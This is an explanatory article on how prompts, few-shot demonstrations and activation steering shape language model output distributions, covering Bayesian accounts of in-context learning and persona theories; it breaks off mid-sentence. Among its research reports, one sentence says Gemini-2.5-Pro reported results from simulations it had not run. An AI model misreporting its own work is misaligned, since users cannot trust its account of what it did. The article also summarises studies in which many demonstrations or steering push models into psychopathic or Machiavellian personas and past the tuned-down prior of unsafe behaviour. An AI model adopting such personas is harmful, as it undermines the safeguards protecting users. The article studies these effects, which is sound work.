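# How prompt detail and examples constrain language model outputs, and their use in steering

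## Prompts, output probabilities and how narrowing is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. A user gives it a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and software builds a reply from those probabilities, one piece at a time. The wording of the prompt changes the probabilities, and so changes which replies are likely. A vague request tends to leave many different replies likely, and adding detail or worked examples usually reduces the number. There are exceptions, and researchers disagree about why prompts have this effect.

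### From single tokens to whole replies

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. English text splits into tokens that mostly match its words, but in an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the twelve-word title of one of Einstein's German papers splits into 27 tokens. The book's running example of prediction is the phrase "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the probabilities for the next word are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". In a step called sampling, software draws one of these words at random according to its probability. It then adds the word to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. After "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77.

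So the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a reply of any length. Write x for the prompt and y₁ to y_N for the N tokens of a reply y. Then:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

The output distribution for a prompt is the set of these values for all possible replies. Since x appears in every factor, the model draws every token, from first to last, conditional on the whole prompt. Each factor also contains the tokens already drawn, so the start of a reply works like an extension of the prompt. For example, once an answer to "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" begins with "Charles", "Darwin" becomes very likely.

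The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. In the toy example the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Temperature is a setting that divides the scores before this step. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. Because temperature can narrow or widen the output with no change in the prompt, a fair comparison between two prompts has to use the same temperature for both.

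### Why "selecting a subset" is loose

A prompt reweights the possible continuations without eliminating any of them. Softmax computes each token's probability using e raised to a power, which is always positive, so every token keeps some probability. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. For example, a prompt about a holiday in China makes a reply about Lisbon very improbable but still possible. The common description of a prompt as selecting a subset of the possible outputs is therefore a decent first approximation, but not exact.

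The small probability left on unlikely replies can matter when people draw many replies. A reply with one chance in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 independent draws. Similarly, Jurafsky and Martin point out that although each odd token is rare, there are so many of them that plain sampling picks one often enough to produce strange sentences.

Probabilities of exactly zero mostly come from the sampling software, which can exclude low-ranked tokens to avoid those strange sentences. One common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales those it kept. With p at 0.9, the toy example keeps "all", "the" and "your" (together 0.92) and drops "that". The prompt still affects which tokens rank too low to be kept, so combining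 a prompt with a cut-off comes closest to literally selecting a subset.

### Base models, assistants and the parts of a prompt

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. A base model can answer a question, because web text contains many lists of questions followed by answers, but it may instead continue with another question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide this into three stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment trains it to produce the response that people (or another model) chose over one they rejected. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as math problems.

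An assistant still produces tokens one at a time, and the product rule still holds. A base model's probabilities estimate how a text of this kind would continue, but an assistant's also reflect what its developers rewarded and are usually far more concentrated. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimate that post-training narrows the distribution by a factor of two to five on the measure defined below.

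Here, "prompt" means all the text that precedes the model's output, including earlier turns of the conversation, though the word often refers only to what the user types. Whoever deploys the model usually places a system prompt first, which sets the role and tone. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. The user's message then contains an instruction ("Translate the following sentence into Hindi") and perhaps details that restrict what would count as a good result. It may also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples, usually questions with their answers. A prompt with two demonstrations is called a "2-shot" prompt. Demonstrations change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

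The last part, prefill, is text that someone places at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. One of the textbook's prompts asks for the sentiment of a review, gives the choices (P) for positive and (N) for negative, and opens the reply with "I believe the best answer is: (". After that bracket, P and N have most of the probability. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefill to programmers for enforcing a format or keeping a character consistent. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software vendor Agno. Anyone who runs a model with openly published weights can still use prefill.

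### Entropy and the branching factor

To say that one prompt narrows the output more than another, one needs a number for how spread out a distribution is. The standard choice is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all the options, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and highest when every option is equally likely. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. Four equally likely words give 4. The toy probabilities after "So long and thanks for" give about 3.4, because "all" and "the" have most of the probability. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the number to about 2.5, and lowering it to 0.1 reduces it to about 1.2, even though the vocabulary still has four words.

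The same sum works for whole replies, with each reply as one option. Its value equals the entropy at the first token, plus the average entropy at the second given the first, and so on to the end. Long replies naturally accumulate more of it. Yang, Li and Holtzman therefore divide by length and define the branching factor as

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length in tokens. They picture a tree in which every node has B branches. After N steps such a tree has B^N leaves, and B is the width at which the number of leaves matches the effective number of replies.

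If a reply is ten tokens long and the branching factor B is 4, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, effective continuations. Halving B to 2 leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which cuts the number by a factor of about a thousand. Far more replies are possible under both prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens, and nearly all of them have some tiny probability under either prompt.

Computing the entropy over every possible reply is infeasible, so the researchers estimate it from 50 sampled replies per prompt. They average the entropy at each step of these replies. For long replies, they instead use the log-probability of the sampled tokens, which converges to nearly the same value. They compute the entropy after top-p truncation, with p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1 in their main experiments, so their B describes the distribution used for sampling and excludes the long tail of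 unlikely tokens.

B can be misleading. It is an average per token, so a longer reply can have a lower B and just as many effective versions. For example, 20 tokens with a B of 2 give the same number as 10 tokens with a B of 4 (2²⁰ = 4¹⁰). This matters because detailed requests often call for longer answers. B also counts wordings, so two replies that recommend the same hotel in different sentences are two branches. For this reason, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measure the spread over topics, which they call semantic entropy. They draw 50 replies to a prompt such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and count how many different foods come up.

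### Specificity belongs to the prompt

Specificity describes the prompt, whereas entropy and B describe the model's outputs. Here it means how many of the acceptable outputs a prompt rules out by what it states. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, the number of constraints in an instruction, but also counts unstated constraints. In its example, "writing an adventure story" is more specific than "writing a story" because every adventure story is a story, but not the reverse. Redundant constraints make a prompt longer but not more specific, so length is only a rough guide to specificity. The paper's specificity estimate, based on these containment relations, had 45% less error, on average, than one based on prompt length.

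Other studies define "specificity" differently. *DETAIL Matters* (2025) scores a prompt's specificity by its perplexity, which is roughly how improbable its wording is according to a language model (GPT-2-medium, for example). The study's detailed prompts did score higher than its vague ones, but a prompt could score low despite firm constraints if its phrasing is common, or score high because its wording is odd, even if it constrains nothing. Results on "specificity" from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable.

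### One request at three levels of detail

Consider a person who wants help with a holiday and might type any of these:

1. "Plan a trip for me."
2. "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July."
3. "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July. We have a six-year-old, want to go by train and see two cities at most. Give one line per day and say whether we need a visa."

The requests get more specific at each level, because any plan that meets the third also meets the second, and any plan that meets the second also meets the first. Added detail can shift the output distribution, narrow it, or make the answers more accurate, and people often talk about these effects as if they were the same.

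Going from the first request to the second shifts the distribution, making plans for Beijing and Xi'an more likely and plans for Italy less likely. Replacing "China" with "Peru" would shift it again, with no obvious reason for its spread to change. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the output shifted but stayed just as narrow. Instructed to produce two answers in the proportion 70 to 30, a post-trained model produced the first answer in all 200 calls. When the proportions were swapped, the model favored the other answer and still did not produce the requested mixture.

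The second request may not narrow the output overall. It settles the destination, but it also adds seven days of sights, meals and routes, which replies to the first request might never have included. The effect also depends on the model. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a post-trained model's replies to open-ended prompts like the one about food cluster on far fewer topics than a base model's. If an assistant already proposes the same country nearly every time someone asks for "a trip", then naming a different country changes the destination but barely reduces the variety of its replies. Going from the second request to the third more clearly narrows the output, at least for the shape of the plan, because "two cities at most" and "one line per day" make many previously likely routes and layouts less likely.

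A narrow output can still be inaccurate. The third visa request leaves out the family's nationality, so a model could answer "no visa needed" in every one of a hundred replies and be wrong for some passports. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports a case in which added detail narrowed the output and moved it further from the correct probabilities. For a die roll, adding a specification such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" raised the average probability of DeepSeek-Chat's answers from 0.3 to 0.593, when each face of a fair die should have about 0.17. The effect depends on the model, since GPT-4.1 generally spread its answers out a little more.

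Accuracy in the broader sense of giving people what they need also depends on which requirements the prompt states. The second request comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which used automatic checks for 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, including travel advice. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather, the share was 22.9%. A user who sends the second request may well get a plan that doesn't mention visas. Adding the question helps, since leaving a requirement unstated lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But as the number of stated requirements rose from one to 19, the rate at which models met each of them fell by as much as 19%. In the third request, adding the line about visas might therefore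 lead the model to ignore the limit on cities.

### What a prompt does, on the rival views

The product rule holds whatever causes these shifts, but researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the model treats a prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, much as a reader updates a guess about a book's genre, and continues it with patterns learned in training. On this view, demonstrations identify a task the model can already do. Others think demonstrations can teach the model something new without changing its weights. Jurafsky and Martin allow for both views in their textbook. They write that examples help mainly by showing the task and the format, but also describe them as a signal from which models can learn novel tasks. Researchers also disagree about what post-training does. Some think it selects one character, the Assistant, from the many whose text the model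 can continue. Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that it moves the model away from simulating a character and towards acting as one, so that the output distribution changes depending on whether the model wrote the text so far.

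## The view that a prompt is evidence about what text to continue

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only to predict text, yet it could often do a new task after a few demonstrations in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that has the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities and doesn't look much like ordinary writing, so it was unclear why this worked.

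In 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell argued that examples in a prompt mostly help a model locate a task it has already learned. Later that year, Xie and colleagues formalized a similar idea, that the prompt is evidence about what kind of text to continue.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose that behind every text there is a latent concept c, meaning an unstated task, topic, style or character that would explain the text so far. For the Marie Curie prompt, one candidate is a list of people with their nationalities and another is a list of people with their occupations. Someone who knew c could predict the reply y directly, with probability p(y | c). Someone who sees only the prompt x has to average over the candidates:

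p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

The sum runs over all concepts c. (Strictly, the first factor should be p(y | c, x), because the reply also has to fit the question at the end of the prompt.) The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / p(x)

Here p(c) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in the training text. The likelihood, p(x | c), is how probable this exact prompt would be as a text of that kind. The posterior, p(c | x), is the product of the two, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the concepts add up to one. Statisticians call this kind of prediction Bayesian model averaging because it averages the predictions of several models, weighting each by its posterior.

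To illustrate the averaging, suppose the nationality list has a prior of 0.3 and the occupation list 0.7. "German" has probability 0.5 after Einstein's name in a nationality list and 0.01 in an occupation list. "Polish" has probability 0.6 after Curie's name in a nationality list and 0.01 in an occupation list. With no demonstrations, the probability of "Polish" is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.19. Adding the Einstein line raises the posterior of the nationality list from 0.3 to about 0.96, and the probability of "Polish" to 0.57. A second demonstration of the same strength raises it to almost 0.60. More demonstrations can't raise it above 0.6, because that is its probability when the list is certain to be of nationalities.

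The same limit applies to narrowing in general. When several concepts have substantial weight, the output distribution is a mixture of what each would produce. Demonstrations that favour one concept remove the others from the mixture, but they can't remove the variety within that concept. If the concept is "adventure story", the replies will still differ a great deal. A detail that is equally probable under every concept doesn't change the weights.

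The best reason to expect such behaviour is how developers train base models. At each step, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies with which each token follows the text so far. If the training text is a mixture of concepts, the sum above gives those frequencies. A model that predicts such text well enough must behave as if it were weighing concepts against each other, even if nothing inside it resembles a list of concepts.

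This argument has gaps, though, because real models only approximate the optimum, and post-training optimizes for a different objective. Prompts also often differ from training text, and a low average penalty on training text guarantees little about unusual inputs. Finally, the sum is so general that one could fit almost any set of predictions by choosing suitable concepts afterwards, so testing the view requires specifying the concepts and likelihoods in advance.

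### How many demonstrations it takes

With two concepts, it is easier to work with odds. Let c be the target concept and c′ the alternative. Dividing one posterior by the other cancels p(x), and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. If the demonstrations are independent, each one adds its own amount to the log likelihood ratio.

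Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 against the target concept and each demonstration is twice as probable under the target as under the alternative. Each demonstration then doubles the odds, so ten bring them to 1,024 to 1,000, just above even. The first five barely change the model's behaviour, because they raise the target's probability only from 0.1% to 3%. The next ten raise it to 97%. The curve is S-shaped even though every demonstration carries the same weight, because equal steps in log odds produce large changes in probability only near the middle.

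In practice, later demonstrations seem to count for less than earlier ones. If the evidence grows only as the square root of the number of demonstrations, reaching even odds takes about 99 demonstrations, because 1,000 is 9.97 doublings and 9.97 squared is about 99.

| Doublings of the odds | Demonstrations, if each counts fully | Demonstrations, if evidence grows as the square root | Probability of the target concept |
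|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 15 | 225 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 99.9% |

The prior matters more under the square-root rule. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 take twice as many doublings to overcome as odds of 1 to 1,000. That means 20 demonstrations instead of 10 if each one doubles the odds, but almost 400 instead of 99 if the evidence grows as the square root of the number of demonstrations.

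### A theorem about unnatural prompts

A list of unrelated people and their nationalities is an unusual document. In a biography, a nationality is usually followed by an occupation, and "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". The transition from one demonstration to the next is therefore improbable under every concept, including the right one. Xie and colleagues asked whether a model that had perfectly learned its training distribution would still infer the right concept from such a prompt.

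"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" studies artificial documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple text generator that moves between unseen states according to a table of transition probabilities and emits a token at each step. Each concept is a different transition table, and the generator draws one concept for each document and uses its table throughout. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer from the earlier tokens which table is in use.

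A prompt in this setting has n demonstrations of k tokens each, where the first k − 1 tokens are the input and the last is the answer. A delimiter token, like a line break, separates the demonstrations, and an unfinished test example follows them. All the demonstrations come from one target concept c\*, but the generator restarts for each one, which produces the unnatural joins.

Consider any rival concept c. Its weight relative to the target after n demonstrations behaves like exp(n·r), where r is the average log likelihood ratio per demonstration. If r is negative, the rival's weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. The proof shows that r is negative if

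KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

Each KL term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Here it is the average evidence one token supplies for the target over the rival. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the delimiter and from the odd way each demonstration starts. Xie and colleagues call this condition distinguishability. When it holds for every rival, as n goes to infinity, the model's top prediction converges to the answer most likely to be correct, and its error rate converges to the lowest possible.

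Only the left side grows with the length of the demonstrations. For example, if each token supplied 0.3 units of evidence and the joins could offset up to 2 units, five-token demonstrations would supply too little (1.5 units), but ten-token demonstrations would supply enough (3 units). Tokens in both the question and the answer count, so the inputs also help to identify the task. If a rival is too similar to the target to meet the condition, its predictions are also similar, so confusing the two causes less error. Under further assumptions, the bound on the extra error in this case falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

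The theorem also assumes that the training data included the target concept, and that the delimiter is not much more common under one concept than another. Because the theorem concerns an ideal predictor, Xie and colleagues also trained real networks on GINC, a small synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, drawn from five concepts. They tested prompts with up to 64 demonstrations of three to ten tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations in both transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) and LSTMs, an older type.

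When the researchers trained a transformer on documents from a single concept, additional demonstrations didn't improve its accuracy. Demonstrations also didn't help when the training data used random transitions, which included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. So varied token sequences weren't enough, and the model needed documents that each kept to one of several concepts. A model trained on the original five concepts also failed on prompts from five new ones. That fits the idea that demonstrations select a known task, though a small network trained on five concepts may not tell us much about a model trained on a large share of the web.

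The theorem does not cover some other results. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, accuracy was 60% for a 4-layer transformer, 81% for 12 layers and 85% for 16, although the two larger models predicted held-out text equally well. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, accuracy was higher with no demonstrations than with a few. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar layout lowered accuracy at first, until further demonstrations made up for it.

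More recent theory has kept the Bayesian framing. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) argues that performance is limited by both the quality of pretraining and uncertainty about which task the prompt poses. A short, ambiguous prompt would therefore limit even a good model's performance.

### Measuring belief in a persona

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply the view to full-sized models. Its main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant model from Meta. The latent concept is a persona, a character whose traits the output expresses. There are five personas, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning.

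For each persona, the researchers had 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The answer that matches the persona is "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half, so a model can't succeed by repeating one word. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 demonstrations, written as earlier turns of a conversation in which the assistant always gave the matching answer. The researchers then measured the probability of the matching answer to a new question and averaged it over 100 random prompts for each number of demonstrations.

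They combined this with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. To find the direction for a persona, they averaged the activations for questions paired with answers that match the persona, then subtracted the average for questions paired with opposite answers. They multiplied this direction by a strength m and added it at layer 12. A negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

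Their formula for the log odds of the matching answer is

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations and b is the log prior odds without steering. The constant a scales the effect of steering, γ scales the effect of the demonstrations, and α sets how quickly the effect of each additional demonstration shrinks. If α is zero, every demonstration counts equally, and if α is one half, the evidence grows as the square root of N, as in the example above. Steering is treated as a change of prior because it adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains.

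The formula also gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona's answer becomes the more likely one:

N\* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the square-root example, N\* is about 99. Steering that doubles the odds five times would cut the remaining gap from 9.97 doublings to 4.97 and lower N\* to about 25. Moderate steering can therefore replace most of the demonstrations.

As expected, the probability of the matching answer rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off with more demonstrations. Positive steering moved the whole curve towards fewer demonstrations, and negative steering moved it towards more. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the probability also followed an S-shaped curve as m increased. The formula has four fitted constants per persona, and the researchers tested it on steering strengths they had left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and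 measured probabilities at these strengths was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the crossover points N\* it was 0.97.

Bigelow and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models and found correlations of 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tends to express, such as an interest in science. The formula also fails when steering is strong. For most personas, the S-shaped pattern held only for strengths between −3 and 3 or between −1.5 and 1.5. Well beyond those ranges, the probability of the matching answer drifted to chance level (0.5), even with many demonstrations.

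### What the fit does not show

The formula has the same form as a logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes/no outcomes, with steering strength and a power of N as its inputs. The good fit is evidence that the effects of steering and demonstrations add up in log odds, which is informative because they might have interfered with each other. But a mechanism without latent concepts could produce the same sum. The data also cannot distinguish a change of prior from a fixed amount of extra evidence, because both add a constant to the log odds.

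The discount α doesn't come from Bayes' rule either. If demonstrations are independent and equally informative, the rule makes the log odds change linearly with their number. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because earlier work had found that the benefit of further demonstrations follows a power law. One could defend it by arguing that the hundredth statement about manipulating people repeats much of the information in the first ninety-nine. But the researchers fitted α to the curves rather than calculating it from the content of the demonstrations.

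The choice of held-out data makes the 0.98 less impressive than it sounds. The researchers left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and kept the others, with all 25 numbers of demonstrations. The formula therefore mostly had to interpolate between nearby measurements, and did not have to predict a new persona or a longer prompt. Many of the measurements also lie on the long plateau near a probability of one, which almost any S-shaped curve would match, so the researchers gave these points less weight in the fitting. The formula fits averages over 100 prompts better than it fits individual prompts, so it is less useful for predicting what one particular user would see.

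Yes/no answers are also a limited measure of a persona. The formula treats the probability of the matching answer as the model's belief in the persona, but a model could agree with narcissistic statements in a questionnaire and still write an ordinary email, and this experiment would not detect the difference. The persona experiments also used only demonstrations that supported the persona. Mixing in demonstrations against it would test Bayes' rule more strictly, because those should subtract from the log odds.

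Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, provide something this work lacks, a direct comparison with rival formulas. They derived a curve for how the probability of the next demonstration should rise with the number n already in the prompt:

p = Σ ρ_c P_c^(Kn+1) / Σ ρ_c P_c^(Kn)

Here ρ_c is the prior probability of concept c, P_c is the probability of a demonstration under c, and K is a fitted constant for how much the model learns from each demonstration. The researchers compared this curve with two power laws and a logistic curve, which make no assumptions about concepts.

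For small models trained on GINC data, the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian curve had the lowest error, 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best (on a scale where the average measured value is 1). It also correctly recovered roughly equal priors, since the researchers had drawn the five concepts equally often. When they fitted the formulas to all the data, the logistic curve fit slightly better.

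The comparison was less favourable on seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, and 0.164 and 0.168 for the two power laws, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models are compatible with a Bayesian account, but say they have not proved it. This seems right to me for curve fits in general, because a smooth curve that rises and levels off is too easy to match for a good fit to be proof.

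An advantage of the Bayesian curve is that its constants are interpretable, so they can support claims about post-training. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that tuning had lowered the prior of unsafe behaviours, but enough demonstrations still brought the posterior close to its maximum. In their experiments on GINC, direct preference optimisation, a form of preference alignment, changed the probabilities within every concept as well as the priors, even for the concept it was supposed to favour. All four formulas fitted worse as that training continued.

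### Drift and the order of the evidence

Curve fits look for agreement with Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for violations. Their test concerns data whose order carries no information, such as flips of the same coin. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. Someone who has seen 50 flips and updates by Bayes' rule should give flip 51 and flip 75 the same probability of heads. Imagining the flips in between adds no information, so on average it should not change the forecast. This is the martingale property:

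p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z₁, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z₁, …, Z_n)

Z₁ to Z_n are the observations so far, and k can be any positive whole number. To test this condition, the researchers had a model generate many continuations of a sequence. They then checked whether its later outputs differed on average from its earlier ones by more than a reference Bayesian model's would. A larger difference means the model is changing its forecast based on data it made up. This would matter, for example, to a drug company that stopped a trial halfway and used a language model to generate the missing patients' data, since the drug's estimated effect could depend on the order in which the model generated them.

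The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 coin flips, most passed on continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent on continuations of 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test with numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 also departed from Bayesian behavior in further tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short verbal records of patients' symptoms and diseases. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with additional data than a Bayesian model's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that the evidence falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

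That conclusion is fair for the exact version of the hypothesis, but the contrast between short and long continuations suggests that an approximate version could still be true. The researchers note that small errors accumulate over a long sequence. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps, and 63% within 100. The test also assumes that the model treats the data as exchangeable. In ordinary text, order usually matters, and a Bayesian reader who suspected that a string of digits came from something other than a coin could reasonably make different forecasts for the next digit and for a later one. The drug company, however, has no reason for such suspicions, because it knows that the order of its patients is irrelevant.

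Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply more directly in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that reordering the same demonstrations changes a model's probabilities, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction. They then measure the departure as the number of extra bits needed to encode the next symbol with the model's probabilities instead of the ideal Bayesian ones. They show that, averaged over orders, this number is the sum of the extra bits needed with the order-averaged prediction and the further bits added by using a single order.

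After 256 random binary symbols, the extra code length was 0.020 bits per symbol for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. For comparison, encoding a fair coin flip takes one bit. With four possible symbols, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The researchers calculated these after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' probabilities, to keep any symbol's probability from being almost zero.

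On its own, a close match after 256 symbols is weak evidence that a model follows Bayes' rule, because by then a predictor that copies the observed frequencies would give nearly the same answers. After a single symbol, however, the frequency rule gives every other symbol zero probability, whereas a Bayesian predictor keeps some probability for symbols that have not appeared. Chlon and colleagues found that the models were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the frequency rule, and that the difference was largest for short sequences. This is probably the best evidence so far that the Bayesian description adds something, but it comes from strings of symbols and numbers, for which one can calculate the right answer. There is no equivalent calculation for a request to plan a holiday, because nobody can write down the true prior over all the concepts in web text.

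Order sensitivity is also weaker evidence against the latent-concept view than it first appears, because the GINC models of Xie and colleagues were highly sensitive to the order of examples even though their training data was generated from latent concepts.

### When the model has to state its beliefs

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal tested explicit belief updating in October 2026. One task, ProteinWorld, uses fictional proteins so that the model can't rely on memory. The prompt lists eight protein classes, their prior probabilities, the exact statistics of six experiments and the results so far. The model has to choose experiments and state a probability for each class. The other task is a game of 20 questions about animals, in which the researchers checked whether the model's stated probabilities agreed with its judgments about individual questions.

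Five open-weight models, answering without reasoning first, departed substantially from Bayes' rule after only a few experiments. By the end, they gave the correct answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. When the three models with a reasoning mode wrote out their working first, they came close to the exact answer in the simpler version of ProteinWorld. In a harder version, which needs numerical simulation, Gemini-2.5-Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run code, it matched the Bayesian agent.

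These results bear only indirectly on the view in this section. A model could weight concepts in a Bayesian way when it predicts tokens and still be unable to report the weights as numbers. The successes are also ambiguous, because a model that writes out Bayes' rule and does the arithmetic has shown that it can apply the rule explicitly, but not that it follows the rule implicitly every time it processes a prompt. Filbry and colleagues do cite earlier work in which transformers trained specifically for Bayesian inference approximated it well, so the architecture itself does not seem to be the obstacle.

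## Does a trained assistant play a character or act for itself?

The argument that a model weighs latent concepts applies best to base models, because post-training has aims other than matching text. A trained assistant might still simulate characters, and the prompt would then help determine which character, or which version of the Assistant, writes the reply. Alternatively, it might treat the Assistant's words as its own actions. The two views overlap, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-wrote the main recent statement of each.

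### Simulators and role play

In 2022, a writer using the name janus argued that models like GPT-3 fit none of the usual categories of AI. They don't seem to pursue goals of their own from one context to the next, yet a prompt can make them behave as if they had goals. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) summarizes the proposed solution, which is to distinguish the simulator (the model) from the simulacra (whatever it simulates, including things with no goals). The model is compared to the laws of physics, which govern how two enemies behave but don't favor either one.

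Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using a game of 20 questions. A person playing the game picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot picks no object and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. Each answer rules out more objects. If a user resampled the last reply, the chatbot could name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues think the model similarly maintains a set of possible characters, which the conversation narrows. This is the latent-concept view with a character as the concept, though they don't claim that the network explicitly represents the characters.

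### An assistant made from fourteen conversations

In 2021, Askell and colleagues used conditioning to build an assistant without any post-training. They wrote a prompt with fourteen conversations in which a character called the Assistant behaves helpfully. They added a user's request at the end, and the model wrote the Assistant's next turn. Since the weights stayed the same, the helpfulness came from the prompt alone.

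If each of the fourteen conversations doubled the odds that the Assistant is helpful and not rude, together they would multiply those odds by 2¹⁴, or 16,384 (about 13 under the square-root rule). Each conversation probably more than doubles the odds, because it can contain hundreds of tokens, many of them evidence about the speaker.

Such an assistant is only as well specified as its examples. If none of the fourteen conversations includes an insult, the model has to infer from its training text how such a character would respond to one. Developers therefore began changing the model's weights, and the question is whether this produced a different kind of thing or only a more definite character.

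### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training mostly makes the assistant character more definite. They claim that pre-training, the initial training on text, teaches a model to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of the Assistant, the persona users mainly interact with. They present the idea as a summary of earlier work, including that of janus and Shanahan.

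A fuller version of *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong states the claims in Bayesian terms. Pre-training supplies a prior over what the Assistant might be like. Each training example, with an input x and a desired reply y, is evidence that favours the versions of the Assistant that would give that reply. In symbols, if a is one possible version of the Assistant and there are n training examples, then

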